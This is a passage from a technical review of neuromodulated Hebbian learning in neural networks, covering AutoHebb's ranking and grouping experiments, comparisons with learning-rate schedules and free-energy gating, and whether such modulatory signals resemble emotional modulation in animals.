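Besides transitive inference and list linking, Levine and colleagues tested the networks on grouping. Nine new items belong to three hidden groups of three. The network receives two items and outputs "same group" or "different group". There are 81 possible pairs, counting both orders and each item paired with itself. The network is trained on 63 of them and then must infer the answers for the other 18. For example, if A belongs with B and B with C, it should infer that A belongs with C.

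Grouping resembles ranking but needs a different solution. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied kernel models, which are statistical models that approximate some neural networks. These models can memorise any set of practised pairs. But if the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many items they share, the models can only respond to a new pair by adding up a value for each item. This is enough for ranking, where the values act as scores.

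It cannot work for grouping. Suppose A and B belong to one group and X and Y to another, and a positive sum means "same" and a negative sum "different". Let s be an item's value when it appears first and t its value when it appears second. Then s(A) + t(B) and s(X) + t(Y) must be positive because each pair comes from one group, and s(A) + t(Y) and s(X) + t(B) must be negative because each pair mixes groups. But the first two sums have the same total as the last two, and that total cannot be both positive and negative.

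In the hardest test, a network learned a ranking and a grouping within one episode, in either order, with different items for each. It received no cue about which task it was doing. Levine and colleagues varied the number of practice trials during meta-training so that the networks could not rely on the tasks changing at a fixed time, and tested them on both tasks only at the end.

### One signal or two

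Levine and colleagues built two versions of AutoHebb. The version with two modulatory signals has two control networks, and each controls its own set of plastic weights. The total strength of a connection is its fixed weight plus both plastic parts.

They compared both versions with eight other models on the single tasks. The most similar were two unmodulated Hebbian networks, one with the plain Hebbian rule and one with the four-term rule that the simulated bees used. The table gives average accuracy on unpractised pairs, where guessing scores 0.5. For ranking, it also leaves out pairs that contain the top or bottom item, since these are easy to get right without inference. The margins are two standard errors over six training runs.

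| Network | Ranking | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two signals | 0.986 ± 0.006 | 0.933 ± 0.014 |
| AutoHebb, one signal | 0.904 ± 0.053 | 0.945 ± 0.042 |
| Unmodulated Hebbian, four-term rule | 0.878 ± 0.022 | 0.844 ± 0.015 |
| Unmodulated Hebbian, plain rule | 0.765 ± 0.040 | 0.717 ± 0.050 |
| ANML | 0.702 ± 0.011 | 0.831 ± 0.005 |

A single signal raised accuracy on the grouping task by ten points over the best unmodulated Hebbian network, far more than the variation between runs would explain. On the ranking task, the gain was under three points and the margins of error overlap, so the signal may have added nothing. Adding a second signal clearly improved ranking but made no measurable difference to grouping.

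Networks that had practised only single rankings could also link two lists, with an accuracy of 0.918 using one signal and 0.976 using two. The best unmodulated Hebbian network reached 0.838. The equivalent test for grouping introduced a tenth item, paired only with one familiar item from its group, and the network had to infer how the new item related to all the others. AutoHebb scored 0.862 with one signal and 0.837 with two, and ANML scored 0.736. The better unmodulated Hebbian network scored 0.571, so modulation had its largest advantage on this test.

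The second signal mattered most when the network had to learn both tasks.

| Network | Ranking, then grouping: ranking | Ranking, then grouping: grouping | Grouping, then ranking: ranking | Grouping, then ranking: grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two signals | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.888 | 0.777 |
| AutoHebb, one signal | 0.700 | 0.567 | 0.637 | 0.548 |
| Unmodulated Hebbian, four-term rule | 0.716 | 0.519 | 0.663 | 0.537 |
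| ANML | 0.630 | 0.700 | 0.617 | 0.693 |
| A-GEM | 0.874 | 0.505 | 0.469 | 0.512 |

A-GEM is a conventional method that keeps the trials from the first task and uses them to restrict later learning. It preserved the ranking but never learned to group.

With two signals, AutoHebb did about equally well on a task whether it came first or last, so it had forgotten very little. Ranking scored 0.877 when it came first and 0.888 when it came last, and grouping scored 0.777 and 0.772. Both tasks still scored well below their single-task results, probably because one set of fixed weights had to handle two kinds of problem. Much of the drop was on pairs from the same group. The network recognised only 61 per cent of these when ranking came first, compared with 91 per cent when grouping was the only task, and it usually answered "different" when it was wrong.

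With one signal, the results were unreliable. The ranking score of 0.700 has a margin of 0.207 and comes from only three runs, so individual runs typically differed from the average by about 0.18. In some runs, the network may have learned the ranking well.

The network with two signals also has twice as many plastic weights and a second set of trained coefficients, so its results do not show that two tasks need two signals. Levine and colleagues did not test a network with two sets of plastic weights under one shared signal. The second signal might let the network store rankings in one set of weights and groups in the other, but they did not analyse how the networks with two signals worked.

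Another experiment used sequences of ten tasks and larger networks, with 512 units per layer and a trainable decay factor that started at about 0.98. At that rate, a plastic weight would keep roughly a third of its value after the 54 practice trials of a grouping task. AutoHebb's average accuracy stayed higher than that of ANML or OML, though it fell faster as the tasks accumulated.

### More items than in training

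Levine and colleagues also took networks trained on rankings of 8 items and tested them on longer lists. With 14 items, AutoHebb with one signal was above chance on every kind of unpractised pair. With 20 items, it still did better than ANML and OML overall, but it was at chance on some pairs. Practice was short for a list of that length, with 57 trials. The first 38 showed each neighbouring pair once in each order, and the other 19 were random repeats.

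AutoHebb's results on grouping were more mixed. After training on groups of three, it coped with groups of four but had trouble with larger ones. As the number of groups increased, AutoHebb continued to recognise pairs from the same group but increasingly put unrelated items together, while ANML increasingly answered "different" to everything. AutoHebb was more accurate with three or four groups, and ANML was more accurate with more than five.

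### A ranking algorithm in a few lines

AutoHebb has no recurrence, so Levine and colleagues could remove one part after another, retrain the network, and see which parts it needed to rank items. They ended up with a network that had no hidden layer. Its fixed weights are 1 for the first item and −1 for the second, so it subtracts the second item's score from the first's. Before learning, an item's score is the sum of its random digits.

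The signal in the trained networks depended mainly on whether the answer was right. Levine and colleagues simplified it to 0 after a right answer and a constant negative value after a wrong one, and the network could still rank items. This gives a short algorithm:

1. Subtract the second item's score from the first item's score. The sign of the difference is the answer.
2. If the answer is right, change nothing.
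3. If it is wrong, subtract η × difference from the first score and add η × difference to the second.

The full version keeps separate scores for an item's appearances in first and second place, but this simplified example uses one score per item. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, the starting scores are 2, 6 and 4, and η is 0.7, a value that Levine and colleagues found to work for eight items. When A is compared with B, the difference is −4, so the network wrongly chooses B. The correction is 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, which raises A to 4.8 and lowers B to 3.2. B is now 0.8 below C, so the next trial with B and C also produces an error. The correction of 0.56 raises B to 3.76 and lowers C to 3.44. The scores are now in the right order, and the network will also choose A over C, a pair it was not trained on.

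The signal in this algorithm indicates only whether the answer was wrong. The size of the correction depends on the output's activity, which is one of the three factors in the rule. A wrong output with strong activity therefore gets a larger correction than one with weak activity, even though the signal is the same. The evolved bees had a similar division between signal and activity.

Levine and colleagues proved that the plastic weights settle if the steps are small enough and some set of weights could get all the practised pairs right. In simulations, the algorithm could rank up to about 1.25 items for each digit in an item, or roughly 125 items with 100 digits each. A basic limit of the learning rule is therefore unlikely to explain the trained network's trouble with 20 items. Too little practice is a more likely reason, although the trained network is more complicated than the algorithm.

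The simplest network that could link lists had one hidden layer and two sets of plastic weights. The weights into the hidden layer recalled the displayed items' earlier partners, and those into the output held the scores. One signal after errors was enough for both sets. The recalled items also affected the choice, whereas in Miconi and Kay's recurrent network recall contributed only to learning.

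Levine and colleagues did not recover an algorithm for grouping. The minimal ranking network cannot do that task because it adds up one value per item. It is therefore still unknown what the signal contributes to grouping, the task where modulation had its clearest benefit.

### What happens when one pair keeps coming back

A learner that changes its weights on every trial can damage a ranking by practising one part of it too much. *Discovering Implied Serial Order Through Model-Free and Model-Based Learning* (Jensen, Terrace and Ferrera, 2019) simulated this with several models, including one based on the Elo ratings used in chess. The Elo model raises the correct item's score and lowers the other's after every trial. These changes get smaller as the result becomes more predictable, but they never stop. After 132 extra trials with items F and G, F's score had risen too far, and the model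 made more errors on other pairs that included F.

Animals seem to cope better with this kind of repetition. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which pigeons learned a list of five items, then saw D and E hundreds of times, and still preferred B to D. In Jensen and colleagues' own experiment, monkeys and students saw the repeated pair, FG, before the rest of the list. When F first appeared with a new item, monkeys chose it less than half the time. Students chose it about 80 per cent of the time but quickly corrected this, so repetition can briefly mislead people.

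Levine and colleagues gave AutoHebb the usual 20 practice trials and then 100 more with only D and E. Its accuracy changed little on any pair. ANML and OML became much less accurate on other pairs containing D or E, and their accuracy on some fell to chance or below. AutoHebb's modulatory signal dropped during the repetition and was fully suppressed after about 20 trials. Meta-training had never included such a sequence, so gradient descent had not directly optimized the network to handle it.

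When the same pair returns in the same order, the input, the fixed weights and the control network are the same as before. Only the plastic weights can make the signal different from last time, either by changing the hidden activity or by changing the answer and therefore the feedback. So the signal falls because of the learning it enabled. Once it reaches zero, the plastic weights stop changing, and the signal stays at zero until a different pair or different feedback arrives.

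This regulation may be quite simple. A signal that responds only to errors will stop once the network answers D and E correctly, and Levine and colleagues note that their minimal algorithm regulates itself in this trivial way. The trained network might do something more subtle, such as reducing the signal as its answers become more confident. The published curve cannot distinguish these possibilities because it averages the signal over 100 episodes. If the network stopped making errors at a different point in each episode, the average would decline gradually even if the signal switched off abruptly in each one.

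### Are all three components essential?

Levine and colleagues conclude that modulation, Hebbian plasticity and meta-training are "jointly essential" to AutoHebb's consistently high performance, at least on these tasks. To test this, they used the unmodulated Hebbian networks as a stand-in for AutoHebb without modulation, and ANML as a stand-in for AutoHebb without Hebbian plasticity. They did not remove one component at a time from AutoHebb itself.

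The unmodulated Hebbian networks are good stand-ins because they share AutoHebb's main design and also receive the feedback. After each choice, the network runs a second time with the outcome as an extra input, and the resulting activity determines the weight changes. Such a network can learn to respond differently after errors, so it has some indirect control over its own plasticity. The large gaps on grouping and on the new group member therefore suggest that a dedicated signal helps even when the network already has the information it needs to regulate learning.

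ANML is a much poorer stand-in. Its gate controls activity, it learns by gradient descent from the correct answer, and later work on its original image task found that the gate made no difference. If ANML does worse than AutoHebb, any of these could be the reason.

The case for meta-training is weaker still. The models without it were conventional methods that also lacked Hebbian plasticity and modulation, and Levine and colleagues tested them only on the two-task sequences. The researchers discovered the minimal ranking algorithm through meta-training, but it works without meta-training, using fixed weights of 1 and −1 and a step size found by simple search.

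The tuning may also have favoured AutoHebb. For the other models, Levine and colleagues chose the settings that worked best on ranking and used them for every task. AutoHebb had one meta-training learning rate for ranking and another for grouping and the two-task sequences. This difference could explain some of the gap on grouping, but it probably doesn't explain why several models stayed at chance.

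None of the comparison models was a transformer. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on rankings of seven items, with new items in each sequence. The transformers had no Hebbian plasticity or modulatory signal and had to work out the order from examples in their input. When their training questions covered only neighbouring pairs, they learned to look up the matching example and failed on most other pairs. When the questions also included distant pairs, as AutoHebb's meta-training did, they learned to infer the order. They could also infer it after training on an unrelated task, fitting linear functions to examples. A neural network can therefore rank items without Hebbian plasticity or modulation. Geerts and colleagues did not test grouping or sequences of tasks, where AutoHebb's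 advantage was largest.

AutoHebb's tasks also suit its way of learning because they have only two possible answers. Feedback that one is wrong therefore identifies the other as right, and reversing the association the network has just used always moves it toward the right answer. With ten possible answers, the same feedback would rule out one and leave nine.

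## What a self-generated signal adds to a learning-rate schedule

When AutoHebb received the same pair of items repeatedly, its modulatory signal fell to zero. An engineer could produce the same curve with a learning-rate schedule, a list of values set before training, so a graph of the signal alone can't show what a network gains by computing it.

### Four degrees of control

The simplest systems, such as the unmodulated networks that Miconi and colleagues used for comparison, have a constant learning rate. A schedule changes the rate over time, regardless of what happens during training. The common cosine schedule multiplies the starting rate by (1 + cos(π × fraction of training completed)) / 2. *NM-Hebb* (Miličević and Grbić, 2025) trains image classifiers with a cosine schedule that starts at 0.001. If this schedule runs down to zero, the rate is 0.0005 halfway through, whether the network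 is doing well or badly.

A designed formula calculates the learning rate from the current state of the system. Velez and Clune designed the one in their two-season network by placing the sources and writing the equation that turned feedback into m. Adam, a standard optimiser, uses a formula that adjusts each weight's step to the recent size of its gradients. The optimiser in *NeuroPlastic* combines three measures of current and past gradients. It raised accuracy on pictures of clothing by about 0.6 percentage points over a version that used only the current gradient. It can also combine the formula with a schedule by phasing in the full formula during a warm-up period.

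Lastly, a system can learn how to compute its signal, as AutoHebb does. Optimisation finds the formula, and researchers then have to work out what the signal responds to. *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller to compute the signal from the current input and a record of every unit's past activity. For each unit, the controller produces four numbers that control how the unit mixes its recent weights with a slow-moving average of them, and how it responds to its input.

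### A gate driven by prediction error

In *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity*, Sawada and Tani (2026) show how much a designed formula can do. They taught a two-armed humanoid robot three repeated movements by guiding its arms. The robot's recurrent network started with random weights and learned by gradient descent throughout the session. It stored only the last 500 observations, or 25 seconds, so learning the current movement could easily erase the others.

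The gate depends on a quantity called variational free energy. Here it combines the network's prediction error over those 500 observations with a small penalty for hidden states that the network did not expect. If s is the natural logarithm of the free energy, the gain g is:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − λ)/T))

effective learning rate = base learning rate × g

This is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. The threshold λ is the value of s at which learning runs at half speed, and T sets how sharply the gate opens. With λ at −8 and T at 0.1, the gain is 0.5 when s is −8, 0.88 when s is −7.8 and 0.12 when s is −8.2. A 22 per cent rise in free energy therefore raises the gain from 0.5 to 0.88.

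With a single threshold, the gate switched between open and closed an average of 718 times per session. Sawada and Tani's main version used two thresholds, which cut the number of switches to 54. A closed gate opens only when s rises above −7, and an open gate closes only when s falls below −9. When s is −8, learning therefore runs at almost full speed or almost stops, depending on whether the gate was already open.

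The tests of the gate used ten recorded teaching sessions, with five sets of starting weights for each. At regular intervals, the network generated 3,000 steps of movement by itself. Coverage is how often all three movements appeared in that output. Retention is how often a movement appeared after it had been missing from the last 500 observations.

| Learning rate | Coverage | Retention |
|---|---|---|
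| Free-energy gate | 45.9% | 23.1% |
| Constant, at the full base rate | 18.9% | 0.0% |
| Constant, at the gate's average rate | 12.5% | 0.2% |
| Recorded gains in shuffled order | 21.3% | 0.5% |
| Recorded gains in reverse order | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Recorded gains shifted by half a period | 17.1% | 2.2% |

The gate mainly affected memory. While a movement was still among the recent observations, the gated network produced it 66.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.6 per cent for the network with a constant full rate. After the movement had been absent for more than 800 updates, the gated network still produced it 30.9 per cent of the time, while the constant-rate network never did. The gate also made movements slightly less precise, with hand positions off by 40 millimetres instead of 36.

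Sawada and Tani chose the thresholds using the same ten recordings, which favours the gate somewhat, but a neighbouring pair of thresholds also gave 19.4 per cent retention. The physical robot learned all three movements in each of four five-minute sessions. Those sessions had no comparison condition, so the evidence for the gate comes only from the recordings.

### The replay argument

If someone records the signal a network produces in one episode and replays it as a learning-rate schedule in the same episode, with the same starting weights and inputs, every weight change will be the same. The signal and the schedule can differ only when events go differently, because the schedule is fixed in advance.

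Suppose food is under a red cup throughout some episodes and under a green cup throughout others. A learner has one plastic weight and chooses red when the weight is positive and green when it is negative. The weight starts at 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.6. The sending activity is 1, and the receiving activity is 1 for red and −1 for green. The responsive signal is −1 after a wrong choice and 0 after a correct one, as in the simplified ranking network of Levine and colleagues.

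The food is under green, but the learner first chooses red and finds nothing. The weight changes by 0.6 × −1 × 1 × 1, or −0.6, and becomes −0.3. The learner then chooses green three times and finds food each time, so the recorded signal is −1, 0, 0, 0. The table compares the responsive signal with a schedule that repeats this recording.

| Trial | Food under green, either signal | Food under red, responsive signal | Food under red, replayed schedule |
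|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red, no food (m = −1) | Red, food (m = 0) | Red, food (m = −1) |
| 2 | Green, food (m = 0) | Red, food (m = 0) | Green, no food (m = 0) |
| 3 | Green, food (m = 0) | Red, food (m = 0) | Green, no food (m = 0) |
| 4 | Green, food (m = 0) | Red, food (m = 0) | Green, no food (m = 0) |

When the food is under red, the schedule reverses a correct choice after the first trial and then leaves the mistake in place. Over the two episodes, the responsive learner finds food seven times out of eight, and the scheduled learner finds it four times.

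No other schedule would do better. The learner receives feedback only through the signal, so under any schedule, no information about where the food is reaches the weight, and the learner makes the same four choices in both episodes. Each choice is correct in exactly one of the two episodes, so the score is always four out of eight.

### Testing a network with another episode's signal

This argument suggests an experiment on a trained network:

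1. Run the network on many episodes and record its signal.
2. Run it on new episodes, but replace its signal with a recording from a different episode.
3. Compare its score with the score it gets when it uses its own signal.

Replaying an episode's own signal in that same episode should change nothing, which is a useful check on the equipment. A network with a constant signal completes the comparison:

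own signal − constant = (replayed signal − constant) + (own signal − replayed signal)

Each term is a score. The first bracket measures the value of a general time course, such as learning fast at first and slowly at the end. The second measures the value of fitting the signal to the events of this episode. If the second bracket is zero, the network could have used a schedule instead.

The second bracket may be too large because the network was never trained with mismatched signals. A fairer comparison would be with a network meta-trained to find the best schedule, using one trainable value of m for each time step, shared across all episodes.

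For AutoHebb's ranking task, the result can be deduced without running the test. Reversing the order of a list leaves the practice pairs unchanged but reverses every correct answer. With a signal replayed from an unrelated episode, the network would give the same answers for both orders, because feedback reaches its weights only through m, and so it would average exactly 50 per cent. With its own signal, the one-signal version scored 90.4 per cent on unpractised pairs, so replay would lower its score by about 40 percentage points.

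That large loss would not prove that ranking requires a responsive signal. The better unmodulated Hebbian network scored 87.8 per cent without a signal, because it received the feedback as an input. The test shows which route the information takes in a given network. It can't distinguish a learned signal from a designed formula, since replay would also lower the score of a network whose signal came from a formula that outputs −1 after every error.

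The result is harder to predict for the recurrent network of Miconi and Kay. Its units receive the reward directly, and their resulting activity helps determine the next weight change. Some information about the reward could therefore reach the plastic weights even with a replayed signal.

No published study appears to have run this test on a learned signal. Sawada and Tani came closest, but they altered a session's own gains rather than using an intact sequence from another session. Shuffling, reversing or shifting the gains separates them from the events that caused them, but it also changes the overall schedule of fast and slow learning. A network with random weights probably needs fast learning at the start, and a reversed recording gives it the gains from the end of the session first. The results rule out the average rate and the mix of values as explanations, but they don't show how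 well a general schedule, fast at first and slower later, would have done.

Psychologists have long used a similar control, called yoking, in which two animals receive the same outcomes but only one animal's actions cause them. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies this design to pairs of language models. Both models receive the same rewards, but only one model's rewards depend on its answers. The study reassigns the rewards rather than the learning signal, and examines how that experience affects later learning.

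### Signals that partly follow a schedule

A learned signal can come to resemble a fixed schedule if the task always has the same timing. In the copying task that Chaudhary gave to plastic transformers, every episode lasts 31 steps, and the symbols always appear in the first five. A schedule that allowed learning only during those five steps would suit every episode. Duan and colleagues found that a varying rate beat a constant one on such tasks, but that result combines the two bracketed terms in the equation above.

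Under the gradient-based rule, Chaudhary's signal may not even have varied the learning rate over time, as a schedule does. It averaged between 0.08 and 0.12 on copying, cue–reward association and photographs. If its maximum is 0.2, as in Duan and colleagues' formula, an untrained gate with an output near zero before squashing would give a signal of about 0.1. After so little training, the gate may have stayed near its starting value.

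Miličević and Grbić's classifiers have a learned gate as well as their cosine schedule. The gate converts the current training error into a number between 0 and 1, which scales a penalty for mismatches between the network's weights and its activity. Miličević and Grbić describe the gate as opening when the error is high and relaxing as the error falls. But the penalty in their equations cannot be negative, so gradient descent on the gate's constants can lower the loss only by closing the gate. The gate's value could therefore decline during training much as a schedule does, even though its input is the error.

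Miconi and Kay's ranking network seems to combine a schedule with a response to reward. When the reward arrives, the network's signal drifts over the episode but is the same for right and wrong answers. One step later, it depends strongly on the reward. Replaying only the drifting part should do little harm if that part works as a schedule, but replaying only the reward-dependent part should damage learning badly.

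A schedule would work less well on the hidden-target task in *Backpropamine*, because the gaps between events vary in length and values tied to time steps would often be mistimed. The plotted signals also changed with the reward. But the networks received the elapsed time as an input, so part of the signal could still have depended on time alone.

AutoHebb has no clock, and the repeated-pair experiment is good evidence that its signal depends on events, because the signal changed when the researchers changed the events. The freezing experiment on the Liège network provides similar evidence by preventing the signal from changing. When the rewards swapped while the signal was frozen, the agent went to the wrong target.

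### The cases compared

The table sets the systems against the five facts from the start of the report, with an ordinary schedule in the first row.

| System | What computes the signal | What it responds to | What it reaches | How long it lasts | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine schedule | Designer, in advance | Elapsed training | All weights | All of training | Size of weight changes |
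| *NeuroPlastic* optimiser | Designed formula | Current and past gradients | Each weight separately | One update, with running averages | Size of weight changes |
| Two-season network | Designed formula | Result of eating | Nodes near two sources | One food item | Plastic weights |
| Grid with spreading error | Designed formula | Output errors | Nearby units | Several steps, fading | Weights |
| Free-energy gate | Designed formula | Recent prediction error | All weights | Until s crosses the other threshold | Size of weight changes |
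| Bee with one neuron | Evolved rule | Landing | Colour connections | One landing | Plastic weights |
| Evolved modulatory neurons | Acting network | Landing, reward and other inputs | Selected neurons | One step | Plastic weights |
| GasNets | Acting network | Node activity and gas levels | Nodes within a radius | Builds up and fades | Unit responses |
| *Backpropamine* | Acting network | Reward, possibly expectations | One layer | One step | Plastic weights |
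| Ranking network | Acting network | Reward and progress through the episode | All recurrent connections | One step | Plastic weights |
| Spiking network | Acting network | Firing rates | Each neuron separately | A short interval | Plastic weights |
| Duan's networks and plastic transformers | Acting network, with a designed limit | Input and internal activity | All plastic layers | One step | Writing and fading of plastic weights |
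| Gated DeltaNet | Each layer | Current token and its context | One memory per head | One token | Writing and fading of memory |
| ANML | Separate gating network | Current image | Each feature separately | One image | Activity, and learning through it |
| Liège network | Separate recurrent network | Past situations, actions and rewards | Every unit, with different effects | Many steps | Unit responses |
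| AutoHebb | Separate control network | Feedback and hidden activity | One set of plastic weights | One trial | Plastic weights |
| NeuMoSync | Separate controller | Input and past activity | Each unit separately | One input | Weights in use and unit responses |
| NM-Hebb gate | Separate small network | Training error | Penalty on one layer, later on all weights | One batch of images | Strength of the penalties |

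A designed signal can be more responsive to outcomes than a learned one. The formula in the two-season network uses feedback, but ANML's learned gate does not. Learning the signal matters most when the useful pattern is hard to guess, as with the ranking network's two-part signal.

### Is meta-training external control?

One might object that none of these networks really controls its own learning, because an outside process shaped the mechanism that computes its signal. For example, Levine and colleagues contrast AutoHebb with models that depend on externally calculated gradients, but AutoHebb's control network was itself trained with such gradients.

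The objection is correct about where the control comes from, but the signal is still not a schedule. Meta-training determines how m depends on activity and feedback, but the values m takes in a new episode depend on what happens in that episode. AutoHebb's items are random, so a new episode almost certainly contains some that the network has never seen, and no list prepared in advance could match the errors it will make on them. The same defence also applies to designed formulas, since Sawada and Tani wrote the equation for their gate without knowing when a person would switch from one arm movement to another.

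If an outside origin were enough to make control external, animals would not control their own learning either. Natural selection shaped the dopamine system over many generations, but dopamine release in a particular animal still depends on what happens to it. The parallel with animals is closest for the networks that Soltoggio and colleagues survey, which also evolved.

The comparison with evolution has limits. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals survive and reproduce, whereas a researcher chooses what a network's score rewards. AutoHebb's meta-training also uses the correct answer to every question, which the network never receives during an episode. Experience can change an animal's neuromodulatory system but not AutoHebb's control weights, although Levine and colleagues note that a control network could have plastic weights too. In *Backpropamine* and the ranking network,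 the recurrent units that produce the signal have plastic connections, so the signal's response can change within an episode.

Meta-training also does not have to represent evolution. Levine and colleagues allow the fixed weights to represent knowledge from earlier in the same life, and Miconi and Kay suggest that the reward-based algorithm they use between episodes can be read as a model of dopamine-based learning. Razavi Rohani and colleagues use no separate meta-training stage. Their controller learns by gradient descent at the same time as the network it controls, though the researchers still supply the correct answers and the measure of error.

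## Whether the modulatory signal resembles emotional modulation

A signal that responds to events differs from a schedule, but a thermostat also responds to events, so this alone does not support the comparison with emotion. The comparison is stronger if, as some neuroscientists think, emotional states consist largely of the action of neuromodulators, the chemicals on which these signals are modelled. Other researchers think an emotion also requires an evaluation of events, a body or a sense of oneself. How closely the signals resemble emotional modulation therefore depends partly on which account of emotion is right.

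### Emotion as a pattern of neuromodulation

Fellous (1999), in *The Neuromodulatory Basis of Emotion*, argued against looking for emotional centres in the brain, because the regions that researchers had linked to emotion all do other things as well. The hypothalamus regulates hormones and thirst, the prefrontal cortex takes part in planning, and the amygdala detects danger. Fellous proposed that an emotional state is the pattern of neuromodulation across many such regions at a given moment. Modulating a memory region changes what an animal learns and recalls, while modulating a reflex pathway changes how it moves.

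Control over plasticity fits easily into this account. In one experiment that Fellous reviews, rats learned to avoid a punishment, and researchers then blocked one type of noradrenaline receptor in the amygdala. The rats remembered less, and larger doses of the blocker impaired their memory more.

But Fellous also held that emotion depends on the pattern of modulation, meaning which substances act and where, and not on the diffuse effect of some chemical. *Backpropamine* and the basic AutoHebb each use a single number, which is hardly a pattern, and the second version of AutoHebb uses only two. The spiking networks come closer because they have a separate signal for each neuron. Fellous's theory is the most favourable to the comparison, but even he says that some modulation has nothing to do with emotion, as when the sight of water increases thirst.

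Fellous returned to the subject in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), arguing that artificial systems have acquired cognitive functions without learning the intrinsic value of things, or which information is most important to learn. He suggests that engineers could give them artificial emotions through computational mechanisms similar to neuromodulation. This proposal for future systems leaves open whether a network like AutoHebb already has part of what he wants.

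### Neuromodulators as settings for learning

In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), Doya observed that human experts had to tune the settings of learning robots, such as the learning rate, by trial and error, whereas even primitive animals adjust to new surroundings without help. He suggested that neuromodulators do this tuning in animals, and that researchers could treat emotion as the tuning system. *Meta-Learning*, a course chapter from OIST, a research institute in Okinawa, summarises the fuller version he published in 2002.

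The scheme uses the quantities of reinforcement learning. After each action, the learner compares what happened with what it expected:

δ = reward + γ × future reward expected now − future reward expected before

new expectation = old expectation + α × δ

Here δ is the prediction error, α is the learning rate, and γ sets how much distant rewards count. Doya assigned δ to dopamine, α to acetylcholine, γ to serotonin, and a fourth quantity to noradrenaline. This fourth quantity determines how consistently the learner picks the action that looks best.

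A three-factor rule with one modulatory signal has to combine the prediction error δ and the learning rate α. Suppose the learner expected a reward of 0.4, received 1 and expects no further reward, so δ is 0.6. If α is 0.1, the expectation rises by 0.06. It would rise by the same amount if δ were 0.12 and α were 0.5. Doya's scheme uses separate chemicals for δ and α, so a large surprise for a slow learner produces different signals from a small surprise for a fast one. In the simple version of *Backpropamine*, M(t) combines both quantities. AutoHebb has a separate learning rate, but it stays constant throughout the episode.

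Several laboratories later found that activating serotonin neurons made animals more willing to wait for a delayed reward, as Doya's hypothesis suggests. But other work described by OIST links the same neurons to switching between choices. In 2021, Grossman and colleagues proposed that serotonin neurons help set the learning rate by monitoring recent prediction errors, a role close to the one Doya gave acetylcholine.

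Doya's argument for linking the tuning of learning to emotion is weaker than the tuning scheme itself. He argued that emotion strongly affects learning and that many mood disorders result from learning systems running out of control. These are good reasons to study emotion and the tuning of learning together, but they don't show that every system that tunes its own learning has something like an emotion. Few people would call the optimiser Adam emotional, for example, although it adjusts its own step sizes.

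### A preferred level of activation

In *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009), the physicist Claudius Gros distinguishes emotional control from neutral control by whether the process has a preferred level of activity. A neutral process switches on whenever the right conditions arise, however often that happens. When an emotional process is more or less active than its preferred level, the system generates a punishment signal and learns to avoid whatever led to this. An angry person, for example, tries to become less angry and tends to repeat whatever worked.

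Gros built a network that generates its own learning signal. Its units are active even when no input arrives. When an input helps determine which units become active next, those units excite a control unit. If the control unit's activity passes a threshold, it releases a signal that lets the connections from the input change by a Hebbian-like rule. Gros classes this signal as neutral because it has no preferred level. He suggests that it could become emotional in a more complete system that got "bored" when it recognised no inputs for a long time and "stressed" when it recognised them continuously.

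AutoHebb's signal is neutral by the same standard. When one pair kept returning, the signal fell to zero, and nothing in the network penalised or corrected this. A designer could add a target, such as an average signal size of 0.3 over the last 20 trials, and penalise departures from it. But AutoHebb could do little to reduce the penalty, because its answer doesn't affect which pair appears next. Such a target would suit the maze agents better, since they can leave a place where they have stopped learning.

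Gros acknowledged that no direct clinical evidence supported his criterion, and in *Emotional control* (2011) he still described the difference between emotional and unconscious regulation as unclear. *Emotional regulation improves deep learning-based image classification* (2026) has a similar aim, with a framework that regulates a network's affective state to keep the network in the best condition for learning. The paper criticises earlier "emotional" networks for ignoring the subjective side of emotion and suggests adding it with models that estimate emotional reactions to stimuli. However, a model trained on examples of emotional reactions may predict them well even if nothing is at stake for the network that uses it.

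### How arousal strengthens memories

The effect of emotional arousal on memory is the closest biological parallel to a gate on plasticity. Three years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, people who had been in downtown Manhattan remembered the day in more detail than people who had been a few miles away in midtown. McGaugh's chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2014) explains how such differences arise.

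Lasting memories form through consolidation, a process that continues for some time after an experience, and arousal during this period can strengthen them. Arousal releases the stress hormones adrenaline and cortisol. Adrenaline hardly enters the brain, but it activates the vagus nerve, which leads to the release of noradrenaline in the amygdala and elsewhere. The amygdala then influences consolidation in other regions. In one experiment, researchers injected a stimulant into rats' brains after training. Injections into the hippocampus improved only memory for places, and injections into the caudate nucleus improved only memory for a cue and its response. Injections into the amygdala improved both.

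The arousing event can come after the learning and have nothing to do with it. In one study, volunteers learned a list of words and then watched either a comedy or a video of surgery. Either video improved memory for the words a week later if the volunteers watched it within 30 minutes of learning them.

This resembles an eligibility trace, which also lets a later signal determine how much of an experience lasts. AutoHebb also separates the part that controls learning from the part that stores what is learned, as the brain does when the amygdala influences other regions. However, AutoHebb has no eligibility trace, so a dramatic event on the next trial cannot strengthen what the network has just learned. The retroactive version of *Backpropamine* could in principle allow this, but in the ranking network the trace lasted only about one step.

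Another difference is that a modulatory signal can be positive or negative, whereas arousal works more like a signal that is always positive. The comedy and the surgery video both strengthened memory, and brain-imaging studies found that the amygdala's contribution depended on the intensity of the emotion, for both pleasant and unpleasant emotions. People generally remember bad experiences better, whereas a negative modulatory signal reverses the association it acts on. Emotional arousal therefore corresponds better to the size of M(t) than to M(t) itself.

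The first part of the ranking network's signal has this feature, because its sign is the same after right and wrong answers. But nothing suggests that it becomes stronger when more is at stake, as arousal does.

### Theories that ask for more

*A Theory of Emotion* (Rolls, 1990) gives a fairly broad definition of emotions as states produced by reinforcing stimuli, roughly rewards and punishments. Many of the modulatory signals would meet this definition, since rewards or errors help to produce them. The signal in the simplified ranking algorithm might also meet it, even though it is just a constant number after each error. A definition that can include such a simple rule does little to explain what is special about emotion.

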